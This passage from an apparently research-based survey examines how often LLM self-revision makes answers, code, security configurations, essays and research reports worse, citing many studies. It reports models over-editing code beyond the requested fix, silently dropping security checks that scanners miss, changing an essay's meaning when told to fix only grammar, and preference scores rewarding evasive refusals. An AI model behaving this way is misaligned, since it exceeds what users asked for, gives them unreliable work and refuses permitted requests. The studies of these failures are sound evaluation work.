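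Starting accuracy accounts for much of the disagreement with Zhang. His models began at 78% to 91% on BoolQ, so they had few wrong answers to fix. Apart from Gemini Pro, the models in the June study began at 9.5% to 42% on the two hard collections, where even a high harm rate turns few answers wrong. The tasks also differ, because a BoolQ question about a short passage has nothing like a list of clauses for the model to work through on its second attempt.

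The remaining gap is hard to explain because the models and procedures also differ. The studies have no model in common, and the June study used mostly newer commercial models. On its two hard collections, the June study also had the model write a critique before revising, whereas Zhang's models usually went straight to a second answer. Its SAT revision prompt added a clause-by-clause check, so some of the gain may have come from better instructions. The models were not given a second independent attempt, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from simply trying again.

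### Frontier models

Some recent commercial models score so high on the first pass that revision can add almost nothing. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that over five runs on the MalAlgoQA question set, GPT-5-mini went from 96.8% to 96.4% after a second pass, and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. The drops are small, but so is the variation between runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.50 points for GPT-5-mini and 0.75 for GPT-5.2. For a model that starts at 96.8%, the rate of fixing wrong answers (R) would have to be 30 times the rate of breaking right ones (H) to break even.

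*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen frontier models on a harder decision, choosing the best of four designs for a system that runs language models on many processors. The models could consult a simulator that predicts how each design will perform, but the researchers had altered one of its calculations. The altered simulator still recommended the best design in half of the problems and a worse one in the other half. After choosing, each model had to review its choice and name any flaw in the simulator that mattered. Each model faced 58 problems three times, so it made 174 choices.

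GPT-6 Astra chose correctly 153 times at first. On review, it corrected 14 of its 21 wrong choices and made one right choice wrong, a harm rate of 0.7%, which brought its total to 166. GPT-5.6 Sol began with 89 correct choices, corrected 31 wrong ones and made 10 right ones wrong, a harm rate of 11%. GPT-5.6 Terra also began with 89, but it corrected 17 wrong choices and made 15 right ones wrong, for a net gain of only two.

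All 15 of Terra's new errors came on problems where the simulator's recommendation was sound, and all 17 corrections came on problems where it was not. The review made Terra less likely to follow the simulator, which produced both the corrections and the errors, but it hardly improved Terra's ability to tell when a recommendation was sound.

Across the thirteen models, reviews corrected 179 wrong choices and turned 50 right ones wrong. Twelve models ended with more correct choices than they began with, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ended with one fewer. This is better than most of Zhang's BoolQ results, but here models could open files during the review that they had skipped earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol read the altered part of the simulator in 4% of its first attempts but had read it by the end of 80% of conversations, so some of its corrections probably came from seeing the evidence for the first time.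 GPT-6 Astra had always read that code before its first choice, so its 14 corrections are stronger evidence that a model can improve by reconsidering.

In *Sci∏vot*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) collected 248 decisions from real research projects in which a senior scientist had overruled an AI agent's plan. Five frontier models had to choose between the agent's plan and the scientist's alternative, using only what the project's files contained at the time. Their average accuracy was 39.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had kept only cases on which the models' answers varied.

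When asked to reconsider, the models repaired 422 errors and made 302 new ones, and accuracy rose to 44.0%. In a second review, they repaired 264 and made 305, and accuracy fell to 42.3%. The totals imply about 2,500 choices, so in the first review the models changed about 31% of their right choices (H) and about 28% of their wrong ones (R). Accuracy rose only because they had started with more wrong choices than right ones, and switching at random between two options would have helped for the same reason.

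### When format repair looks like correction

All these figures depend on a program that finds the final answer in the model's text and grades it. If a model runs out of space before stating its answer, or states it in an unexpected form, the program usually marks the response wrong. A revision that states the same answer properly then counts as a repair, even though the reasoning has not improved.

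*The Calibration Floor* separates the two effects by sorting answers according to whether the program could read them:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} - \Delta_{\text{lost}}$$

The content term is the net gain on questions where the program could read both the draft and the revision. The recovered term covers questions with an unreadable draft and a right revision, and the lost term covers those with a right draft and an unreadable revision. Each term is a share of all questions, so together they give the exact change in accuracy.

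On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, revision appeared to improve Qwen3.5-9B by 14.5 points, but 13.8 of those points came from answers that were unreadable before revision and readable after it. Qwen3.5-2B appeared to gain 8.0 points on the same test, but it lost 2.3 points where both the original and revised answers were readable. With an earlier set of prompts, under which it often ran out of space while revising, Qwen3.5-2B had appeared to lose 5.3 points.

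When an unreadable answer becomes readable, its content may also have changed, so sorting the answers does not establish what caused the gain. The researchers therefore kept the text each model had already written and forced the model to finish it with an answer in a valid form, such as an option letter. Where unreadable drafts were common, this removed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent gain and the content term. For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, the gain shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. The remainder could be real correction, or the forced ending may itself have helped the model settle on an answer.

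The problem persists in two much larger models, Hy3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra, which the researchers accessed over the internet. Both appeared to gain, by between 8.0 and 27.5 points across five tests, but the content term was zero in all five. But between 22% and 49% of their drafts were unreadable, so the remaining answers may not be typical.

Some corrections pass this check. On TriviaQA, a test of short factual answers, Qwen3.5-4B gained 3.3 points, of which 3.0 came from changed content. In the two smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, changes in content lowered scores by 2.3 to 5.3 points on five of the six tests.

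### Llama's 25-point gain

The largest gain in Zhang's table of counts needs the same scrutiny. Llama-3.1-8B solved 17.4% of the GSM8K problems in its drafts and 43.0% after revision. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta introduced the model, reports a score of 84.5% for it on the same test. Meta's prompt included eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, which would help. But if the model can solve 84.5% of the problems, at least 880 of the 1,089 drafts that Zhang marked wrong were attempts at problems it could solve.

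Other models also started with low scores. In Zhang's runs, Llama-3.1-70B started at 35.5%, compared with Meta's figure of 95.1%, and Mixtral-8x22B started at 25.1%, compared with a reported 88.2%. Of the 28 models, 18 started below 50% on school mathematics.

Unreadable answers could account for some of this, but Zhang reports their number for only two models, not including Llama-3.1-8B. One of the two, Olmo-3-7B, solved just 40.4% of the problems, though only 18 of its 1,319 drafts were unreadable. Its run allowed only 256 tokens per answer. If the limit cut a solution short, the marking program may have taken a number from the middle of the working as the final answer. The draft would then count as readable but wrong, and even the decomposition above would treat its repair as a change of content.

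The 25.5-point gain came from a second attempt that recovered some of the accuracy Llama-3.1-8B had lost on the first, and the result was still only about half the published score. The gain is therefore not evidence that the model can correct its best work. Fixing the first prompt would improve this model's answers far more than adding a revision.

The same rates would have a very different effect from a proper starting point. With H at 19.1% and R at 35.0%, revision breaks even at a starting accuracy of 65%. At 84.5%, it would lower accuracy by about 11 points. This is only an illustration, because both rates would change if the model wrote its drafts under better conditions. The problems it still got wrong would be harder, which would probably reduce R. H might also fall if some of the 44 broken answers were unreadable or cut short.

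The drafts in Zhang's BoolQ results are less exposed to this problem, because every model began at 78% or higher, which leaves little room for unreadable answers. Unreadable answers are harder to rule out in the revisions. Devstral-2 fell to 30.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, so it may have stopped giving answers that the program could read. The other BoolQ losses don't show this sign, and they came from models that answered most questions correctly before being asked to check.

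## How often code repair breaks something else

A reviser has better evidence about a program than about an essay, because a computer can run the program and report what failed. The repair loop uses that evidence in four steps:

1. The model writes a program.
2. The system runs tests on it, or checks it with a scanner, a tool that searches code for known weaknesses without running it.
3. The system adds the error messages to the prompt.
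4. The model rewrites the program, and the loop returns to step 2 until every check passes or the allowed rounds run out.

A regression is a test or check that passed before a change and fails after it. It means the revision lost something the draft got right, but the revision isn't necessarily worse overall. For example, it might fix three failing tests and break one that had passed.

Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, describe a typical regression in a Java library for running commands on other machines. One function escaped special characters so that Windows would not misread them, and another identified which characters the program still needed to escape. A developer changed the first function to handle the percent sign but did not update the second, so the program escaped percent signs twice, and the bug appeared in code that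 nobody had edited. Human programmers often make such mistakes. Ho and colleagues cite studies of the Linux kernel and Google's Chromium browser project in which about half of all bugs were regressions.

### Repair with error messages

Error messages can make revision very effective. In *MultiFileTest*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked eleven models to write unit tests, short programs that check whether the parts of a larger program work. Each model then rewrote its tests using the error messages they had produced. The table shows results for 20 Python projects. A line of the project is covered if the tests run it.

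| Model | Correct tests, before | After | Lines covered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Pro | 77% | 91% | 76% | 87% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 64% | 86% | 51% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 66% | 51% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (6.7B) | 37% | 18% | 39% | 20% |
| CodeLlama (7B) | 16% | 0% | 41% | 5% |

Claude-3.5-Sonnet's gain is the most convincing. It wrote about 18 tests per project both times, and the number of correct tests rose from 10.4 to 15.6. Gemini-3.0-Pro's gain came partly from writing fewer tests. Its total fell from 27.5 to 24.5 per project, while the number of correct tests rose only from 21.5 to 22.2.

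The small models in the table lost many of their correct tests. CodeLlama tended to explain how to fix the tests instead of rewriting them. GPT-o1, a stronger model, also did worse on the JavaScript projects, dropping from 33.3 correct tests per project to 12.3 after seeing its errors.

Repair has a similar benefit on short programming problems. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) found that all seven models tested improved when given up to five attempts at each problem and shown the errors from running each attempt.

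*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) found that revision worked better when the model saw the results of running its code. The study gave the same drafts to Self-Refine, which relies on the model's own critique, and to Self-Debug, which also shows the model what happened when the program ran. Across 21 combinations of model and benchmark, Self-Debug raised accuracy in 16, by up to 9.57 percentage points, and left it unchanged in five. It rarely damaged a correct draft. Self-Refine raised accuracy in four combinations but lowered it in 16, by up to 8.07 points, because it broke more programs than it repaired.

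### Fixing bugs that do not exist

Without test results, the critic has to decide whether the program has a bug. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* examined Self-Refine on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. Revision did not reliably raise the share of problems solved, and often lowered it. Critics reported flaws in working programs, and revisers introduced real bugs while trying to fix those flaws.

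This happened even when the critic and the reviser were equally capable. The researchers tried smaller critics to save money, but these made the problem worse and added so many rounds to the loop that the total cost went up.

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) measured this kind of damage round by round. Two small models repeatedly looked for bugs in C++ programs that people had submitted to 20 contest problems, 40 programs for each, without seeing test results or any record of earlier rounds. In one version of the experiment, the model rewrote the whole file each time, and in the other it replaced a single passage. The table covers runs that began with a correct program and used no random sampling.

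| Model and type of edit | Working programs broken per round | Broken programs repaired per round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one passage | 29.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 16.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one passage | 42.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 9.9% | 1.6% |

These are the harm rate H and the recovery rate R for a single round. If both stayed constant, repeated revision would move accuracy towards the break-even point, R/(R + H). For Gemini's one-passage edits, that point is about 17%, however many programs worked at the start. This is a rough guide because in some runs the model stops changing the program.

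Other runs cycled between versions of the program. In one, Gemini changed a length calculation from "l − k + 1" to "l − k", then changed it back in the next round. Each critique supported the version already in the program, but the edit then replaced it. Because the model had no record of earlier rounds, it could repeat this indefinitely.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a direction in Qwen's internal activity that tracked whether the model judged a program to have a bug. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction stopped the model from editing, so it left every correct program intact but repaired none of the wrong ones. Making a model edit less readily does not by itself make it better at telling good code from bad.

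### Repairing cloud configurations

Much larger samples come from infrastructure code, the text files that specify which servers, storage and permissions a cloud provider should set up. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large on 458 infrastructure-code tasks. After each draft, one tool checked whether the file was valid, and a scanner, Checkov, tested it against security rules. The models then received the errors and had up to five rounds to fix them.

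The researchers ran the tasks under different prompts and settings, producing 5,968 timelines, each following one task in one setup from the first draft to the last repair. They made an inclusive count and a strict count of the security checks that passed in one version and failed in the next.

| | Inclusive count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines with a regression | 823 (13.8%) | 194 (3.3%) |
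| Rounds with a regression, out of 4,440 | 1,103 (24.8%) | 231 (5.2%) |
| Individual regressions | 2,639 | 282 |

The counts differ because one check can apply to several parts of a file. Suppose a file sets up two encrypted storage buckets, and a revision removes encryption from one. The encryption check now fails for that bucket and still passes for the other. The inclusive count records a regression because the check used to pass and now fails somewhere. The strict count does not, because it requires the check to have passed everywhere before and to fail everywhere now.

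Each count has a serious flaw. If one bucket is encrypted and another isn't, and the revision changes neither, the inclusive count still records a regression, because the check passed on one bucket before the revision and failed on the other after it. The strict count would miss a revision that removed encryption from nine buckets out of ten. The true rate probably lies between the two counts. Agyekum and Santos regard 3.3% as the defensible figure for research, but advise people running real systems to investigate the inclusive count's alerts as well.

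The choice of count can erase a difference between models. When the models could look up security documentation, Mistral had regressions in 32.6% to 41.2% of timelines under the inclusive count, and Gemini in 1.9% to 4.7%. Under the strict count, neither model had any.

For training data, the rates per round are more useful than the rates per timeline, because each round consists of a draft and its revision, which a developer could turn into a preference pair. There were only 4,440 comparable rounds for 5,968 timelines, so the timeline rates include at least 1,528 timelines with no round in which a regression could appear.

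Even so, many of the revisions counted in the 5.2% and 24.8% figures may have fixed more checks than they broke, so these figures don't measure what share of revisions were worse than their drafts.

The model changed an average of 140 lines in rounds with a regression, compared with 54 in other rounds. In 79.0% of the rounds with a regression, it had reorganised the file by adding, removing or replacing whole resources, which could remove security settings. An automatic classifier assigned these causes, and nobody checked its labels by hand.

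Wang-Lin and colleagues found that replacing one passage broke more programs than rewriting the whole file. The infrastructure study suggests that smaller edits are safer, but it only observed which revisions happened to be large, whereas Wang-Lin and colleagues varied the type of edit directly. Large rewrites may be more common for difficult tasks or long files, which have more to break. However, the contest programs had a median length of about 40 lines, short enough for a model to rewrite without losing track of much. Neither result settles which type of edit is safer in a large project.

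### What best-so-far reporting hides

Researchers often report the best result a loop has reached so far. This number cannot fall, because a bad revision leaves the earlier best result in place. In the infrastructure study, the best-so-far pass rate rose from 73% to 83%. The average for the versions present in each round told a slightly different story:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
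| Security checks passed | 73.2% | 74.7% | 81.7% | 83.1% | 83.4% | 82.6% |
| Timelines measured | 2,649 | 3,151 | 2,726 | 1,878 | 1,393 | 1,029 |

Agyekum and Santos attribute the drop in round five to checks that had passed earlier but now failed. The changing mix of tasks could also explain some of the drop, because a timeline ended once its file passed every check, so later rounds had a larger share of harder tasks.

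Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) avoided this problem in *Looping Is Not Reliability* by following the same runs throughout. They had Qwen2.5-7B revise 30 faulty Python functions three times each, in five separate runs, and gave it current test results before every revision.

| Revision | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct now | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Correct at some point so far | 82.0% | 84.7% | 85.3% |

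By the third revision, 16.0% of the runs had produced a correct program and then revised it into an incorrect one. The bottom row on its own would show steady progress, but a training method that kept only the last version would use the programs in the top row.

The loop made the model continue even after all the tests had passed, which a well-designed system would not do. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues gave the same model correct programs and let it return them unchanged, and it broke only 5 of 135. In all five cases, the model replied that it was done but included no code, and the system treated the reply as a failed patch.

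Accurate feedback can also become harmful if it arrives late. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model broke 34 of 135 correct programs when it received a failure report from an older version of the program, compared with 4 when the report was current. In one task, which involved a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet, an earlier revision had corrected the shift from 12 to 4. When the 7-billion-parameter model was shown the old report, it changed the shift back to 12 in all five runs.

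Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three rounds, because most of the improvement has happened by then. That limit may not suit other repair loops. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) compared several repair tools and found that their behaviour depended more on how they checked the code and gave feedback than on which model they used.

### Security flaws that a scanner misses

A program can keep working while becoming easier to attack. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) tracked 400 samples of C and Java code through repeated rounds of "improvements" under four kinds of prompt. After five rounds, the code had 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities. This is an increase in the number of flaws, so it isn't comparable with the 13.8% of infrastructure timelines that had a regression. The prompts also asked for general improvements, which gives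 a model more freedom than a request to fix a reported error.

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran 96 chains of revisions with GPT-4o. After ten rounds, the code in 43.7% of the chains had more vulnerabilities than it started with. When prompts explicitly asked for stronger security, 28.6% of chains still ended up worse. They attribute this to competing goals, with the model gradually dropping protections that no test requires as it works on features, speed and readability.

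Chen and colleagues tried to remedy this by running a security scanner after each round and rejecting any version that triggered a new warning. The rate of hidden degradation, in which a protection is lost or weakened without a scanner warning, rose from 12.5% to 20.8%.

A scanner blocks only the damage that its rules describe, so the model can still make harmful changes that it misses. Suppose a program checks that a requested file is inside a permitted folder before opening it, and a revision deletes the check. If the scanner has no rule for this kind of missing check, it reports nothing and the system accepts the revision.

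Chen and colleagues reduced hidden degradation to 2.1% with a stricter system that ran tests and a scanner, limited the size of each change, and rejected versions that removed protections it had identified beforehand. But a language model counted the hidden problems in the final code, so these rates depend partly on how well that model recognises security flaws.

### Over-repair

A revision can also fix the reported bug and add changes that nobody needed. Suppose a shop's program has a function that averages a list of payments, and it crashes when the list is empty. One guard, a line that returns 0 for an empty list, solves the problem. The reviser adds six:

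- return 0 if the list is empty
- return 0 if the list is missing
- skip any entry that is not a number
- skip any negative entry
- reduce any payment above 10,000 to 10,000
- return 0 if anything else goes wrong

The new function passes the tests, which cover an ordinary list and an empty one. But the shop records refunds as negative payments. For payments of 30, 20 and −5, the old function returned 15 and the new one returns 25. If the payment file is damaged, the function may now report an average of 0 where it used to stop with an error. The revision has broken working behaviour, but it counts as a clean repair because no test covers that behaviour.

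Tests written by the model itself may not help much. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 6,728 patches that 18 models produced for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. In 52.0% of the 5,439 patches that included changes to tests, the model added all the surviving tests after the last necessary code change. Only 8.7% recorded a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards. A model that writes its tests this late can easily test for what its new code does, including the parts that should not be there.

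The benchmark's own tests have gaps too. The researchers checked them by making 1,962 small changes to the code, and by the paper's figures the tests missed about 23% of the changes.

Revisions can damage speed and readability even more easily without anyone noticing, since most tests check neither. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, reports that a Self-Refine prompt made CodeLlama-70B's programs slower on an efficiency benchmark. A more cautious method in the review, EffiLearner, speeds up only programs that already pass the public tests. The programs' success rate on hidden tests fell by at most 0.5%.

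### Coding agents

Most current coding tools are agents, which can open files, run commands and edit a project over many steps. Public rankings give little idea of how often agents cause regressions. SWE-bench reruns tests that passed before the agent's change, but its leaderboards do not show those results, as *TDAD* (2026) points out. *TDAD* also cites a study of 33,000 changes that agents proposed on GitHub, in which regressions were among the most common reasons for rejection.

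*TensorBench* (2026) measured regressions directly, using tasks in a numerical computing framework. The table shows how often an agent's patch broke at least one existing test.

| Agent | Patches that broke an existing test |
|---|---|
| Codex 5.3 | 28.1% |
| Codex 5.4 | 36.7% |
| Codex 5.5 | 23.6% |
| Claude 4.6 | 27.1% |
| Claude 4.7 | 16.1% |

The newest agent in each family did best, but Codex 5.4 broke existing tests more often than Codex 5.3 even though it solved more tasks. A higher success rate therefore does not guarantee fewer regressions.

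The most recent measurements are from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (November 2026), which gave ten models chains of requests for changes to the same project and examined the first failure in each chain. Regressions were the most common kind for every model, at 37% to 55% of first failures. Language models assigned the causes, so these shares are approximate. Unlike the *TensorBench* figures, they don't give the chance that any one patch breaks something, because they cover only failures.

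The agents mostly broke their own earlier work. Of the 1,251 cases in which a previously passing test failed, 1,111 involved tests for an earlier request in the same chain. The agent had written the code for that request, but it had never seen the tests and no longer had the conversation in which it did the work. In one case, an agent redesigned some decorators (code that wraps a function to change its behaviour) after concluding that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It had established their behaviour itself while working on the eighth request, and two tests from that request then failed.

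## How often constitutional and open-ended revisions make a response worse

Someone has to decide what counts as a worse essay, piece of advice or refusal, and the verdict depends on what they look for. These responses don't come with tests like the ones that can show a program no longer does something it used to do.

Suppose a revision makes a reply to a delicate question two points safer and one point less useful. If safety has a weight of $w$ and usefulness a weight of $1-w$, the overall change is

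$$2w - (1-w) = 3w - 1$$

The revision improves the response if safety counts for more than a third of the total, and makes it worse if safety counts for less. Reading the two replies more closely won't settle how much safety should count.

Ordinary editing can also improve a text by one standard and worsen it by another. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had argued that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for the cars. Claude Haiku was given an expert's comments on the essay and asked to correct only the grammar, but it wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. This reverses the student's reason, though a judge who looked only at the prose might well prefer Haiku's version.

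In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave some of them a chatbot. Those who used it to write much of the text were about as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote alone, but rated them as less creative and much less in their own voice.

### Harmlessness and helpfulness in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then scored the drafts and revisions with preference models (reward models trained on human comparisons). One scored harmlessness, another helpfulness, and a third a mixture of both.

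The average harmlessness score and the mixed score rose with every revision, while the helpfulness score fell. The researchers read samples and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. The benefit of later revisions was harder to see.

Some loss of helpfulness was intended, since a reply that declines to explain how to break into a neighbour's wifi is less helpful to the person asking. But the helpfulness score would also fall if a revision deleted sound, harmless advice, and the average does not separate these cases.

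The harmlessness score is ambiguous too. Anthropic had earlier asked workers to choose the more harmless of two responses, which probably favoured evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". When it tested the finished models, it told workers to prefer a reply that explained its objection if both were equally harmless. The preference models still learned from the older comparisons, and Bai and colleagues think this probably led the mixed model to reward evasiveness. A revision could therefore score higher by replacing a thoughtful answer with a flat refusal, although the researchers rarely saw evasive revisions in their samples.

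They also warn that preference-model scores become less calibrated at higher values, so differences between high scores predict people's preferences less reliably. A point gained in the fourth round may therefore reflect a much smaller preference than a point gained in the first, or no preference at all.

The paper reports average scores, not the share of revisions that were worse than their drafts. If 80 of 100 answers gain a point and the other 20 lose one, the average rises by 0.6 even though a fifth of the answers got worse. The rising curve is therefore evidence that constitutional revision reduces harm on average, but developers can't use it to estimate how often a revision makes an answer worse. That rate matters because the model later trained on the revisions from all four rounds, including any that were worse than their drafts.

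Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critique was necessary by asking models of different sizes to revise their answers with and without one. Writing a critique first raised the harmlessness scores of smaller models but made almost no difference for large ones. In samples from the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. Because the revision instruction was already to remove harmful content, a capable model probably had little need for an accurate critique.

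### Constitutional revision in small models

The method depends on a model recognising harm in its own answer, and small models vary widely in how well they do this. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first suppressed the models' refusals through abliteration, which removes one direction from a model's internal activity. This made it easier to attribute any improvement to the critique and revision. They then gave each model 90 harmful requests, 15 from each of six categories.

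The two models built on Llama improved most. One of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons before it answers, gave no harmful revised answers in several categories. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B improved much less, mainly because their critiques failed to identify the harm. Some critiques suggested improvements to the harmful answer. For example, a critic that judges a fraudulent email only as writing might advise making it more persuasive.

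Llama-3.1-8B tended to fail differently. It often identified the harm but only added warnings, leaving the dangerous content in place. Such a revision looks more responsible than the draft but can be used to do just as much damage.

Abliteration, the step that removed the models' refusals, may partly explain the difference between them by making Qwen2.5 a poor critic. Qwen2.5's accuracy on a test of everyday moral judgements fell from 73.7% before abliteration to 53.7% after it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Llama-3.1's accuracy barely changed, from 60.2% to 59.4%.

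The test also favoured revision. The revision prompt included an instruction to refuse politely if the question was harmful. Every question was harmful, so a model could succeed by following that instruction and ignoring the critique. The set contained no harmless requests, so the test couldn't measure how often the procedure spoils a good answer. While developing their prompts, Chacón Menke and Phan had found that models sometimes flagged and changed harmless answers. To prevent this, they added "if necessary" to the advice on refusing and listed the kinds of harm explicitly.

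### Revising against a checklist

For general writing, a checklist can replace one vague judgement with several narrower ones. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law essays from the California bar exam and humanities questions from Korean universities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response correctly identifies the main phenomenon in a passage. GPT-4.1 marks the response, which passes only if the answer to every question is yes.

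The 34 models wrote a draft and could then revise it up to four times. In the self-guided test, they received no feedback and decided for themselves when to stop. In the guided test, they learned which items they had failed. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

| Model | Draft | After self-guided revision | After guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
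| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.2 | 3.7 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Self-guided revision lowered the scores of 20 models and raised those of 14, but no score changed by more than 2.6 points. Commercial reasoning models did best, with nine of the 11 improving. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current ones may do better.

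Even a small net loss can mean that revision made many of the best answers worse. After one revision, the share of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's answers that met every item fell from 9.4% to 7.1%, so at least 24% of the answers that had met every item no longer did. Llama 4 Maverick's share fell from 6.5% to 4.9%, so it lost at least 25% of such answers.

A response passes only if it meets every item, so the score doesn't show when a revision makes an already failing draft worse. If a draft meets eight items out of ten and its revision meets five, both simply fail. Around 70% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's drafts failed at least one item, and for weaker models the share was above 90%. A developer who paired these drafts with their revisions would need to know how many items each one met.

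Lee and colleagues also gave two models the whole checklist without telling them which items they had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 70.7% in one revision, and Llama-3.1-70B from 4.7% to 45.0%. When models received feedback on only half of the items, they handled those well but still struggled with the rest. Much of the difficulty is therefore knowing what the reader wants, and a developer without a checklist would have trouble telling the model that.

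Results varied by field. Without guidance, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, much more than either gained overall. Law makes up 14% of the problems, so Claude's gain there amounts to about 11 essays. Because mathematics makes up nearly a third of the problems, the overall scores only partly measure open-ended writing.

### What a report loses when it gains something else

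Trade-offs are easier to see in long reports, where a revision can improve one section and damage another. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. After each revision, a judge model checked whether the report still covered the points on an expert checklist. The table gives the share of points that the revision covered less well, out of those the draft had covered fully or in part.

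| Request to the agent | Range across agents | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect on the report and revise it | 8.5–20.5% | 13% |
| Change the format | 14.0–27.8% | 21% |
| Add or correct one piece of content | 23.5–38.6% | 31% |

The agents usually made more than 90% of the requested changes, so a developer who checked only for those changes would count most of the revisions as successes.

Revision can also improve a report's presentation while making its citations worse. When Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research reflected on its reports and revised them, their presentation scores rose by 2.5 to 6.0 points on three sets of questions, but the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell by 56 to 67 points. In 68% of cases, the revised report contained no citations.

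Chen and colleagues had a separate model with its own search tool do the revision. For OpenAI's agent, this cut the share of damaged points from 29.6% to 10.7% on requests about content, and coverage improved overall. But support for cited claims fell by 30.4 points, compared with 22.2 when the agent revised its own report.

In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash review and revise its reports on 50 research tasks without outside feedback. The revised reports met 199 criteria that the originals had missed and missed 198 that the originals had met, a net gain of one. They met 28 more criteria for breadth and depth, but 18 fewer for factual accuracy, five fewer for presentation and four fewer for citations. The revisions would probably suit readers who wanted broad coverage better than those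 who needed reliable facts.

After a first round of feedback about gaps in the research, GPT-4.1 met 208 more criteria than before. After a second round, it gained 219 criteria and lost 281. As with mathematics, revision was riskier for better drafts. The reports that failed to improve in the second round had averaged 66.2 points beforehand, while those that improved had averaged 44.7.

These agents write each new version from scratch, so some of the losses may not occur when a model edits an existing text. In the second round, GPT-4.1 kept less than 2% of the five-word sequences in its previous report and lost 24% of the criteria it had met. DeepSeek kept 27% of the sequences and lost 9% of the criteria it had met. This is consistent with the idea that keeping more of the text helps maintain quality, although DeepSeek was also the stronger model. In both studies, judge models graded each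 version separately, so inconsistent grading probably accounts for some of the apparent losses.

### When readers compare the versions blind

The best evidence in favour of open-ended revision comes from human readers. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites machine learning papers to make them clearer. One model scores a paper against criteria chosen because they predict citations, and another proposes edits. The system scores each edited version and continues from the best one so far, for up to 120 rounds. The editing model replaces individual passages because it tended to shorten papers drastically when it had to write them out in full.

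Three readers with machine learning experience then compared each of 364 revised papers with its original, without knowing which was which. The last column shows how many papers would fall into each row if every reader had a 74% chance of choosing the revision for every paper.

| Readers who preferred the revision | Papers | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 174 (47.8%) | 150 |
| 2 of 3 | 113 (31.0%) | 155 |
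| 1 of 3 | 65 (17.9%) | 53 |
| 0 of 3 | 12 (3.3%) | 6 |

The revisions won 813 of the 1,092 votes (74%) and a majority on 287 papers (79%). Readers can disagree about a revision that isn't worse, so losing a quarter of the votes doesn't mean that a quarter of the revisions were worse. If every revision had the same chance of winning each vote, disagreement between readers alone would have given the original a majority on about 59 papers. The original won a majority on 77. Readers therefore agreed more often than this simple model predicts, and some of the revisions probably were worse to read. Only 12 revisions lost all three votes.

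Some of those votes may also have been between versions that were about equally good. Readers had to say which paper was of higher quality, and the results include no ties.

Readers can prefer a revision that introduces errors, because someone comparing two versions for clarity may not notice a small change in the description of an experiment. Zhao and colleagues instructed the system not to change the science and blocked edits to tables, but they acknowledge that they can't guarantee it introduced no inaccuracies.

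The readers also saw only versions produced by a long search. The predicted score of borderline papers rose by an average of 3.33 points with that search and 1.46 points without it. A single unchecked revision would probably have won fewer votes.

### Damage over long chains of edits

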